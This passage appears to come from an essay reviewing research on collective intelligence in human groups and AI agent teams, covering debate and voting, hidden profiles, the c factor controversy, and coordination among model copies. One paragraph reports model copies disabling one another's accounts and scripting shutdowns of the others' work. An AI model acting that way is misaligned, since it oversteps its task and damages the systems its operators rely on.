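*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the answer's share of an ordinary question-and-answer exchange. Five agents debating for three rounds, with *r* at one quarter, use as much compute as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 25 separate answers. If the debate beats a vote among five agents, the extra compute could explain why. If it loses, we can rule out a gain from talking without equalizing compute, because the vote used less.

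Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debate questions from MMLU-Pro. They got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with less computation, though the difference is well within the margin of error. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so unanimity was a much weaker sign of a right answer after a debate.

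### One person who knows what the whole group knows

Discussion helps a group more when its members know different things. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates, Ann, who has six merits, and Bob, who has four. Everyone knows all of Bob's merits, but each person knows only two of Ann's, and no two people know any of the same ones. Each of them therefore sees Bob ahead by four to two, although Ann is ahead by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and the group has to pool its information to discover that Ann has more merits.

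In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups to choose between candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, more than 80% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only part of it, fewer than a quarter did. Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each of three people independently has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. The discussion therefore favours the candidate supported by the shared facts, even if nobody is biased.

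Here, comparing the group with one individual who has all the members' information is more informative than comparing it with its average or best member. Every member has misleading information, so neither of those is a very demanding baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made the full-information comparison with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose among four candidates.

| Method | Right answers |
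|---|---|
| One agent with all the information, one attempt | 92.5% |
| Picking at random | 25% |
| Five agents with part of the information each, debating | 18.2% |
| Agents with part of the information each, voting without debate at nearly the same cost | 1% |

The debate beat the vote by 17 percentage points but was still worse than picking at random. Compared only with the vote, the debate would look like a success for collective intelligence. In 94% of the debates, at least one agent left out a fact that it had and some others lacked. Stronger models have trouble with such problems too. Pappu and colleagues cite a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which leading 2025 models failed in much the same way as people do.

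### The same test for one agent and for many

Another approach is to give individuals and groups the same general test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition suggests how, since it applies to any kind of agent. Their formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*μ*, *π*)

where *π* is the agent and the sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much, so simple environments have the most weight. No computer can calculate *K* in general, so any practical test has to approximate the formula.

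Chmait, Dowe and colleagues used a test derived from this idea in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*. Agents move around a grid with two objects, Good and Evil, that follow repeating patterns. An agent gets 1 point for being on the same cell as Good and half a point for being next to it, and loses the same amounts for being on or next to Evil. It can see only the cells next to it. Chmait and colleagues tested each kind of agent alone and in groups of ten, running each setup 1,000 times for 50 steps, and averaged the points per step.

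| Who took the test | Small grid (about 10 × 10) | Large grid (about 30 × 30) |
|---|---|---|
| One simple searcher | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten searchers who pool what they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ten searchers who follow whoever has found the most reward | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten searchers who imitate an expert when they see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| The expert alone | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The expert knows where Good, the object the searchers are looking for, will go next. Groups of searchers always beat a lone searcher, but none of them beat the lone expert. Imitating the expert worked best on the small grid and poorly on the large one, presumably because the searchers rarely came across the expert there. Pooling information helped most when there was a large area to search. When Chmait and colleagues started everyone next to Good, searchers did equally well alone and in groups, so the groups' whole advantage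 had come from finding Good.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of individuals and groups on the same scale, but the group's score is the average of its members' scores. If one searcher stayed on Good throughout while the other nine wandered far from both objects, the group would score only 0.1. An average would be a poor measure for an ant colony, which may need only one scout to find food. The test measures how well an average member does in a group, and it doesn't treat the group as a single agent with its own goal. A group of ten can also see up to ten times as many cells as one searcher, and the test didn't include a lone searcher that could see as many.

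### One agent with the same budget

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, want researchers to make up for such advantages by reporting a ratio:

*Γ* = *Φ_M* / *Φ_S*

*Φ_M* is the team's performance, and *Φ_S* is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the team's entire budget. If the team solves 78% of the problems and the single agent solves 84%, *Γ* is 0.78/0.84, or about 0.93, and the budget would be better used on one agent. It is hard to be sure that the single agent is performing as well as it could, and a badly designed one makes the team look better by comparison.

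Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should have the advantage if it makes full use of its information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the agent has to go on, and *M* the message that it would pass to a colleague. Then

*I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*)

because the message is made from *C* and can't contain anything more about the answer. Whatever a colleague could work out from the message, the agent could work out too, by writing the message and reading it itself. The argument doesn't apply if the colleague has information of its own, as in a hidden profile. It also concerns the best possible use of information, which real models don't achieve.

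They tested it on questions that require several facts in a row, with one agent and five kinds of team. Each had the same limit on "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model writes while working towards its answer. With a limit of 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29% and debating agents 37%, though neither could reason much within that limit. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 41.8% to 38.8%. At 10,000, it had 42.6% and the best kind of team had 42.3%. So the single agent was clearly better with a moderate budget, but there was almost no difference with a large one. Actual token use still varied under the same limit. At 1,000 tokens, one of the models used about half as many working alone as in a team.

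Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the text that the agents had to read with random ones. The single agent was ahead when 30% were replaced, but a team that worked through the question in steps was clearly better at 70%. This fits the theory, since a single agent loses its advantage when it can't make good use of the information it has.

Those questions required no action. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks that require using tools over many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software. It compared 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, and gave each team the same maximum total number of steps as a single agent. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8% over the single agent's 34.9%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team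 did worse than a single agent. The lowest score was 17%, for a team whose members worked separately, compared with 56.8% for the single agent.

The difference makes sense given the tasks. Several analysts can search company filings and news at the same time. But making a wall in Minecraft can take just three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. Splitting these steps among agents only adds messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent got right more than about 45% of the time, presumably because there was less to gain. The gains in finance are large, but equal steps don't guarantee equal resource use. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the teams' overhead ranged from 58% to 515% of what a single agent used.

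When time is scarce, one agent with four times as long isn't a real alternative to four agents. If a share *p* of a job can be divided evenly among *n* agents, they need at least (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n* of the time that one agent needs. If 80% of the job can be divided, four agents need at least 40% of the time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also counts the time spent communicating. If everyone talks to everyone, and each colleague takes up a share *c* of an agent's time, the share left for work is 1 − *c*(*n* − 1). With *c* at 5%, ten agents do the work of 5.5, and 21 agents have no time left for work. If the same 21 agents report through a hierarchy, about 90% of their time remains. So a group might lose to one agent because of how it is organised, even though the same members would win if they were better organised.

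### Whether anyone's ability is purely individual

All these comparisons assume that we can measure what a person does alone. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) object in *Socially-Minded Intelligence* that tests of individuals leave out what the social environment contributes. A test taken alone will underrate someone who normally solves problems with other people, and it may overrate someone who always works alone because it doesn't include any situation in which cooperation would help. Many of the environments in Legg and Hutter's definition contain other people, so knowing whom to ask is part of intelligence.

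Even a navigator working alone uses language and charts that came from other people, and an AI model working alone uses what it learned from text by millions of people. An individual baseline therefore always measures what a person or model can do with particular equipment and training.

The comparison can still be fair if both sides have the same equipment. The crew speaks the same language and uses the same charts as the navigator, so language and charts don't explain why one of them plots the better course. The comparison is less fair when the background suits one side better. Most students have years of practice at taking exams alone and very little at taking them in groups, so an experiment with students may underestimate what practised teams can do. Researchers can avoid some of these problems when they design the experiment. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, for example, requires the single agent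 to have any outside tool that the team can use to check its answers.

Bingley and colleagues also point out that research on collective intelligence is mostly about how members help a group reach its goals, and seldom about how a group helps its members reach theirs. Their example is a researcher who wants to be first author of widely cited papers. A united laboratory that shares credit evenly might be the better collective, but the researcher might do better in a divided one that lets them claim more first authorships. This difference wouldn't show up in any of the five baselines, because they all concern how well the group does. Chmait and colleagues' test comes closer, since it adds up what each member gains for itself.

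## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Research on the c factor tests whether a group that does well on one kind of task tends to do well on others, as people do. As Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) explain in *g versus c*, most researchers used to doubt this and thought that a team that wrote good intelligence reports might be no use at drafting a strategy. A group can score high on the c factor without beating any individual baseline, so the review *Collective intelligence in teams* treats this research separately from work on whether teams outperform their members.

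Groups have a general intelligence of their own only if their scores on different tasks correlate, one ability explains the correlation, and that ability differs from the members' abilities. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

### The 2010 experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in randomly assigned groups. Forty groups of three worked together for up to five hours in Study 1. The table shows how strongly the groups' scores on five tasks correlated, and each task's weight on the general factor.

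| | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral judgements | Shopping plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | | | | | 0.32 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.30 | | | | 0.73 |
| Moral judgements | 0.12 | 0.27 | | | 0.36 |
| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | | 0.57 |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their weights. For puzzles and typing, the product is 0.73 × 0.69 = 0.50, which matches the correlation in the groups' scores. The product for brainstorming and moral judgements, 0.12, also matches, and the products for the other pairs are fairly close to the observed correlations.

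Researchers usually report how much of the variation in scores the factor captures. They rescale the scores so that each task contributes one unit of variation, five in all, and then find the weighted total of the five scores that captures the most. Here it captured 2.17 units, or 43%, and the next factor captured 18%. If the tasks had nothing in common, the figure would be 20%. For *k* tasks with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly

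(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.28, that gives 42%, so the 43% mostly reflects the average correlation. The 43% also includes luck and skills specific to one task. Counting only what the tasks share lowers the figure to 31%.

A general factor is calculated the same way for groups as for people, but its interpretation changes because a group's score already reflects its members' abilities. Suppose we assign people at random to groups of three who never meet, and average each group's scores on every test. Averaging divides both the variance of each test and the covariance between tests by three, so the correlations stay the same. We would therefore find a general factor among these groups even though their members had never done anything together.

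Average IQ also varies less between groups than IQ does between individuals. The standard deviation is 15 points for individuals, but only 8.7 for the average of three people chosen at random. This makes the effect of members' intelligence harder to detect in groups than in individuals, especially with only 40 groups.

At the end of Study 1, each group played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the c factor predicted how well it played (*r* = 0.52), while its members' average intelligence (*r* = 0.18) and highest intelligence (*r* = 0.13) were not significant predictors. Average and highest intelligence were not significantly correlated with c either (*r* = 0.19 and 0.27). But with 40 groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to be significant by the usual standard, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

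Study 2 had 152 groups of two to five people. The first factor captured 44% of the variation and the next 20%, and the result held when some of the groups took ten tasks. This time the final task was to design a building within strict rules. More intelligent people did better among the 63 who worked alone (*r* = 0.33), but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict its score (*r* = 0.18). In a regression that included both c and average intelligence, a group one standard deviation higher on c scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on the design task, compared with 0.05 for average intelligence.

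Woolley and colleagues then combined the two studies to see what went with a high c.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Highest intelligence of any member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people look at photographs of eyes and judge what the person is thinking or feeling. Women scored higher on it than men, which largely explains the result for the proportion of women. The turn-taking result comes only from groups whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke. It suggests that groups do worse when a few people dominate the conversation, but people may also speak up more when their group is doing well. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

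### Whether group scores correlate

There is good evidence that groups' scores on different tasks usually correlate. Rowe and colleagues collected 171 correlations between group tasks from 12 samples, and 163 were positive, though most were below 0.3. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor explained 44% of the variation, almost the same as in the 2010 study.

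The pooled analysis included only the team's own studies with its own online test, about half of them published, and left out tests that other researchers had designed, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*. This matters because, according to the 2021 review, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly.

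The clearest failure to find the c factor came from Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis, who tested 86 groups that communicated only by text. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports that groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. They concluded that the c factor is really an ability to work well face to face. But Engel and colleagues had found the factor in 36 groups using text chat, where it explained 41% of the variation, compared with 49% in groups that could speak. So the choice of tasks may matter more than the medium. Barlow and Dennis used only three tasks: brainstorming, choosing college applicants, and planning a shopping trip.

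Their study also shows a weakness in the usual standard that the first factor should capture 30% to 50% of the variation. Their first factor captured 42%, but with three tasks it would capture at least a third even if the tasks were completely unrelated.

Scores can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and suspected that some groups had made little effort. If one group in ten didn't try and scored two standard deviations lower on every task, otherwise unrelated scores would correlate at 0.26, about as strongly as in the real studies.

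This calculation shows only that low effort could produce the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support this explanation. Motivation did not predict c, which is also some evidence against the low-effort explanation, although people who aren't trying may not admit it on a questionnaire.

### Whether one ability explains the correlations

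Credé and Howardson's main objection is that the general factor explains little of the variation in how well groups do on many of the tasks. The share it explains for each task is the square of that task's weight. In Study 1, this share was 53% for the visual puzzles but only 10% for brainstorming. Among the ten tasks in Study 2, it ranged from 56% for completing words to 1% for moral judgements, with 5% for the shopping plan.

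Across eight samples, the 2021 review found that a general factor explained an average of 30% of the variance in groups' scores. Some statisticians recommend a minimum of 50%, but that may be too strict, because it would also count against the g factor. When Rowe gave 85 people a four-part test of individual intelligence, the general factor again explained 30%. Woolley, Kim and Malone also argue that Credé and Howardson misinterpreted the evidence on this point.

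Even a perfect fit would not show that groups have one general ability. Suppose groups have ten unrelated skills, such as listening, dividing up work and keeping track of time. Each of five tasks draws equally on four of these skills, and any two tasks have exactly one skill in common. Every pair of tasks then correlates at 0.25, because the two tasks share one of their four skills. A single-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, and the first factor captures 40% of the variation, even though there is no general ability. Critics of the g factor have raised similar doubts about general intelligence in individuals.

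Researchers have therefore tried models with several factors. For their 2024 paper, Rowe's team gave 29 groups of students two vocabulary tests, visual puzzles, a brainstorming task and questions about a short film. The best-fitting model had two factors, one for the vocabulary tests and one for the other tasks. Rowe and colleagues relate these factors to a theory that distinguishes acquired knowledge from reasoning ability in individuals.

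But the evidence for two factors over one is weak. By the usual test, chance alone would produce an improvement in fit this large about 7% of the time, and neither model fitted well. Two vocabulary tests are also likely to correlate with each other simply because both measure vocabulary. Social sensitivity had a correlation of 0.27 with the total group score, close to its 0.26 correlation with c in 2010, but with only 29 groups this was not significant. The results for turn-taking and the proportion of women went in the opposite direction from the original ones.

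The strongest evidence for more than one factor comes from supporters of the c factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from 22 studies with the same total number of groups and people as the 2021 analysis. A hierarchical model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fit the data better than the alternatives they tried. This need not conflict with a general factor, since psychologists also describe individual intelligence using hierarchies with g at the top. But it suggests that a single c score leaves out something important.

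A separate reason to believe in a general ability is that c predicts how well groups do on tasks outside the test. The 2021 review found an average correlation of 0.26 across eight samples and 857 groups, though results varied widely and Woolley and her collaborators had conducted nearly all the studies. In Rowe's later study, the total group score did not significantly predict how well groups ranked equipment for survival on the moon (0.11). It did correlate with marks for group assignments at university (0.47), but only 30 students supplied their marks, and their individual intelligence correlated with those marks nearly as strongly (0.40).

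How useful it is to work in a group also depends heavily on the task. *The Task Space* reports that groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. This is compatible with a c factor, because the same groups could still do better than other groups on tasks that suit individuals better. But knowing that a group has a high c isn't enough to decide whether to use it instead of an individual.

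### Whether the ability differs from the members' own

Bates and Gupta (2017) agree that groups' scores on different tasks correlate, but attribute this to the members' intelligence. They tested 26 groups of two to four people and then 80 groups of three, and every correlation between tasks was positive. Members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups (a correlation of about 0.9). They considered the underlying relationship "indistinguishable from 100%".

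This is far from the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues found. Other independent studies fall between the two. In the 2021 review, the correlation between members' IQ and c averages 0.10 in three samples from Woolley and her collaborators, and 0.32 in two samples from other researchers.

Noise in the tests can explain only part of the gap. If the true correlation were 0.9 and noise made up 30% of the variation in each score, the observed correlation would still be 0.63. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks resembled ordinary intelligence tests, whereas the 2010 tasks included typing and moral judgements. In Rowe's 2024 study, members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with how well the group solved visual puzzles, but at only 0.24 with its total score.

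But the choice of tasks is not a complete explanation either. In Study 1 of the 2010 paper, the individual test and one of the group tasks both used visual puzzles, but the correlation between them was only 0.19. The difference between 0.19 and 0.69 is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few groups.

Average IQ may also be a poor summary of what the members contribute. If two people in a trio do all the work, the average includes someone who did nothing. It also treats a trio with IQs of 130, 115 and 100 the same as one with 116, 115 and 114. Bates and Gupta's position therefore doesn't depend entirely on average IQ being a good predictor.

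Researchers also dispute how well each measure predicts later performance. The 2021 review found that members' average IQ barely correlated with performance on the later group tasks (0.06, from five samples), which seems to favour c. But earlier reviews of a larger literature found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, slightly higher than the 0.26 for c. Rowe and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the samples they reviewed were too small to reliably detect correlations of this size.

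Riedl and colleagues' pooled analysis found a larger role for members' skill than the 2010 paper did. How the group worked together predicted c most strongly, followed by individual skill and then the group's composition. On this account, c is related to the members' abilities but distinct from them.

Individual ability also includes more than IQ. Social sensitivity, one of the better predictors of c in 2010, is a trait each member has before the group meets. If socially sensitive people improve any group they join, c could be only weakly related to IQ and still come from the individuals. To show that a group has an ability of its own, researchers would have to rule out everything members take with them from one group to the next.

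### Why a c factor would not show that a group has a mind

Like the g factor, a c factor describes differences within a population, and it need not come from anything the groups do as units. For example, schools with good marks in mathematics tend to have good marks in history too, perhaps because they admit stronger pupils, but that is no reason to think that a school has a mind.

A high score on an intelligence test doesn't require a unit either. Kosinski and colleagues gave people a standard test of visual puzzles online, then took the most common answer to each puzzle from random sets of people who had never worked together. The 2021 review reports that individuals averaged an IQ of 122, while sets of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. These sets were aggregates, and the researchers could have formed different ones from the same answers.

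On List and Pettit's account, a group agent has its own goals and beliefs and keeps them consistent over time. In the 2010 study, experimenters assembled groups at random and gave them tasks for a few hours. The groups may have formed shared aims in that time, but none of the tests measured this. A group can also be an agent even if there is no c factor. If all courts were equally good at each kind of case, there would be no differences between them for a factor to describe, but each court might still keep its judgements consistent and act on them.

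### An experiment that could decide the dispute

Most existing studies test each group once, so they can't separate what the members bring from what is special about their combination. An experiment could separate the two by moving the same people between groups. In the simplest version, four people, A, B, C and D, work in every possible pair. Suppose they score as follows on the visual puzzles.

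| Pair | Score | Prediction from the two members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| C and D | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| A and C | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| B and D | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| A and D | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B and C | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The predictions assume that each person adds the same amount to any pair. The amounts that best fit the scores are 6 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. These amounts reflect everything a person brings to each pair, including IQ, social sensitivity, effort and typing speed. The members' records can't explain the differences between the predicted and actual scores. For instance, A and B do better together than we would expect from their scores with other people.

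One task is not enough to show a general ability, because A and B may have been lucky or have complementary skills for puzzles. The pairs would need to do many other tasks, on more than one day. If A and B also did better than predicted at brainstorming, typing and planning, and other pairs also tended to stay above or below their predictions across tasks, the groups would have a general ability beyond what each member contributes. If the differences from the predictions were unrelated from task to task, the c factor would come from the members, as Bates and Gupta think, although not necessarily from their IQ. If the differences carried over only among similar tasks, groups would have several narrower abilities of their own.

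An experiment to test whether groups have a general intelligence would have to be large. Rowe and colleagues calculate that researchers need 84 groups to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably and 782 to detect one of 0.1. If 240 people each worked in four different trios, there would be 320 groups, which should be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 even though the groups share members. Each group would need to do at least nine tasks to show whether there are several factors beneath a general one, and only two of the 19 samples in the 2021 review included that many. Researchers would also have to vary the order of the tasks and use new questions each time, because people improve with practice.

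Each trio should probably work together for several sessions before taking the tests. Kommol and colleagues' model fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. Newly formed trios might show no ability of their own simply because they have not had time to develop one.

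## Whether copies of one AI model form a collective

Moving people between trios is informative because the people differ. If A, B, C and D were fresh copies of one AI model, all the pairs would be equivalent, and any differences in their scores would be due to chance. Many AI teams are made up of such copies. A developer trains a model, whose abilities are encoded in a huge set of numbers called weights, and then runs it many times at once. It is not obvious whether such a team has many members or one member working in many places.

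Whether copies of one AI model form a collective depends partly on what they share besides their weights. Each copy usually has its own memory, or context, which is the text it has received and written so far. It may also have its own role, such as programmer or tester, and its own goal, so that one copy can succeed while another fails.

Shared weights make copies behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 Claude agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

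This kind of similarity limits what a developer gains by adding copies. Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates then helps only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent estimators, and 10,000 copies are worth about ten. But the formula applies only when everyone answers the same question, and copies can also divide up the work.

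Separate memories make a big difference, even between copies with the same weights. Anthropic gave groups of four copies a hidden-profile task, in which each copy had some facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model at this task, chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time. The copies in a group had to tell one another what they knew, and with every model except Mythos 5 they usually failed to.

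Copies of a model don't necessarily share an aim just because they share weights, and they can even fight. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled.

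### Telling exact copies apart

Suppose two copies also have exactly the same context. Some philosophers hold that things with all the same properties must be one thing, a principle called the identity of indiscernibles. Doubrovinski answers with the same test as for the two ships with identical logbooks, which is to change one copy and see whether the other changes.

The proof uses a row of cells that each hold two bits. The first bits form the same pattern in two places, and the second bits are all 0. One rule leaves every bit in place, and another shifts the second bits one cell to the right at every step. Since the second bits are all 0, both rules produce the same history. But if someone changes the second bits in the left-hand pattern, the change eventually reaches the right-hand pattern only under the shifting rule.

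This is a theorem about cellular automata, but a record of what an AI team did can be just as uninformative. The list of names doesn't show whether the 18 agents that chose the same name copied it from one another or whether the same model responded in the same way to the same request. The second explanation is more likely because the agents all started at once. A researcher could test this by changing the name in one agent's notes and seeing whether the others' choices changed.

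Such a test measures how much information passes from one agent to another. Suppose the researcher changes 1,000 bits of one agent's notes, and 50 of them can be worked out from what another agent does later. On Doubrovinski's definitions, the agents are separated if we ignore leaks of 50 bits, and the change has passed between them only if we ignore the loss of the other 950. They are therefore two individuals at any tolerance between 50 and 950 bits. Agents that send each other short summaries would mostly be like this, whereas two agents that kept all their notes in one shared file would be much closer to a single individual.

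### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether copies of a model can act as a unit with very little contact. Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't send messages or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know how many others were playing. Robert Goldstone and colleagues devised the game for people, who reliably succeed by taking on different roles.

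A sensible player working alone would guess the middle of the remaining range each time, but when ten players all do this, they get stuck.

| Round | Every agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | Too low |
| 3 | 18 | 180 | Too high |
| 4 | 15 | 150 | Too high |
| 5 | 13 | 130 | Too low |
| 6 | 14 | 140 | Too high |

Ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so these agents can only go back and forth between 130 and 140. Seven guesses of 14 and three of 13 would add up to 137, but the feedback gives no agent a reason to choose one number over the other. In Riedl's simulations, agents like these generally succeeded only when the target was divisible by the size of the group.

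Real copies can do better because a language model's output is partly random. Each agent's own guesses also stay in its memory, so a chance difference in one round can last into later ones. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each extra agent reduced the odds by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37% of those for a group of three.

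In the main experiment, 200 groups of ten played under each of three prompts. The first, a plain prompt, explained the game. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and asked agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. All three prompts recommended guessing the midpoint, the strategy that traps identical players.

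Riedl then measured synergy, which is the information that agents carry only jointly. Riedl also measured how well any three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. To allow for chance, Riedl calculated the same scores on data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total the same but removes the record of who guessed what. The other rearranged short blocks of rounds, which breaks the link between earlier and later play.

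| | Plain | Personas | Personas, and think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn such systems "from mere aggregates to higher-order collectives". The best evidence is the result for three agents, which was very unlikely to be due to chance in the groups whose agents thought about the others. The other groups showed no sign of it. The agents in the groups that thought about the others also differed from one another most consistently, as people do when they take on roles. However, even the plain groups were not aggregates in the strict sense, since each agent's guess affected the feedback that all of them received.

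The evidence about synergy is less convincing. Significant synergy between pairs was least common in the groups that Riedl considers the most unified. In those groups, three agents predicted the next error no better than the best two of them did, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to shared information. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two, which groups showed synergy between pairs depended on the baseline. The groups with the other two prompts showed it when compared with shuffled data, but only the groups that thought about the others showed it when compared with the simulated midpoint players.

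Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the *Ψ* test, which compares predictions from the group as a whole with predictions from its members. That is below the roughly 5% expected by chance. Riedl's case rests on the pooled result from all 600 groups, which was clearly positive. A small tendency across many groups could produce this pattern, but we could infer little from it about any particular group.

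The prompts also made no significant difference to how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. That fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Riedl didn't test whether thinking about the others would help without personas.

The main measures gave similar results for three other large models. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth. Agents running on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to interpret the group's feedback.

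None of this shows that a team beats a single agent, and Riedl says the experiment was not meant to. The game is hard only because ten agents must produce the total together. One agent choosing the total alone could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses.

Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy requires parts that differ in some way, since perfectly synchronised clones can supply only redundant information. This is true of copies that do exactly the same thing, but copies of one model can differ just by having different contexts, like two officers who each hold half of a code. Shared weights therefore make synergy harder to achieve in some tasks but don't rule it out.

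### Two million agents on Moltbook

On Moltbook, over two million AI agents can post and reply freely. They run on several models, so many share weights, but not all. For their Superminds Test, Li and colleagues added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, whose posts contained tasks. The test has three levels, each meant to be a precondition for the one above.

The top level is joint reasoning. Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and 98.4% of the posts received no comments. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three questions (0.14%). On their own, GPT-5.2 answered 7% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

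Most of that gap comes from questions that got no comments, so the 35 that did are a better test of whether discussion helped. The discussions got three right, GPT-5.2 got five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. These numbers are too small to mean much. In another part of the same research, GPT-5.2 answered the same 35 questions again without help and got only three right.

Of 111 comments, about three-quarters were superficial or irrelevant, and only four contained correct reasoning. Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models as background. Three models then answered more questions correctly, five answered fewer correctly, and one's score did not change.

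The middle level tests whether agents can combine information from several others. For example, a post might contain a question about how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while separate comments give her 40 games a year and her average of 21 points a game. The answer is 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no outside comments. The other ten got 17 in total. Twelve of these were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of the 12 were right. So the agents that tried the task could usually do it, but we can't be sure about those that never replied.

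At the lowest level, agents only had to continue a count. If the last number was 6 and the rule was to add two, the next agent had to write 8. Even so, 35 of the 50 posts got no response. The rest drew 17 comments, and only six of these continued the count correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interact too rarely and too superficially for collective intelligence to appear. In their figures for the whole platform, popular posts attracted up to about ten different repliers, but even these threads averaged at most 1.5 levels of replies. A reply on Moltbook hardly ever led to another reply, whereas honeybee dancers recruit more dancers.

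This is strong evidence that having many agents is not enough, but it doesn't show what the same agents could do together if they had a reason to. Nobody had asked them to solve exam questions or continue a count. To know how much of the silence is specific to AI agents, researchers would have to put the same posts on a human forum, where most would probably go unanswered too.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

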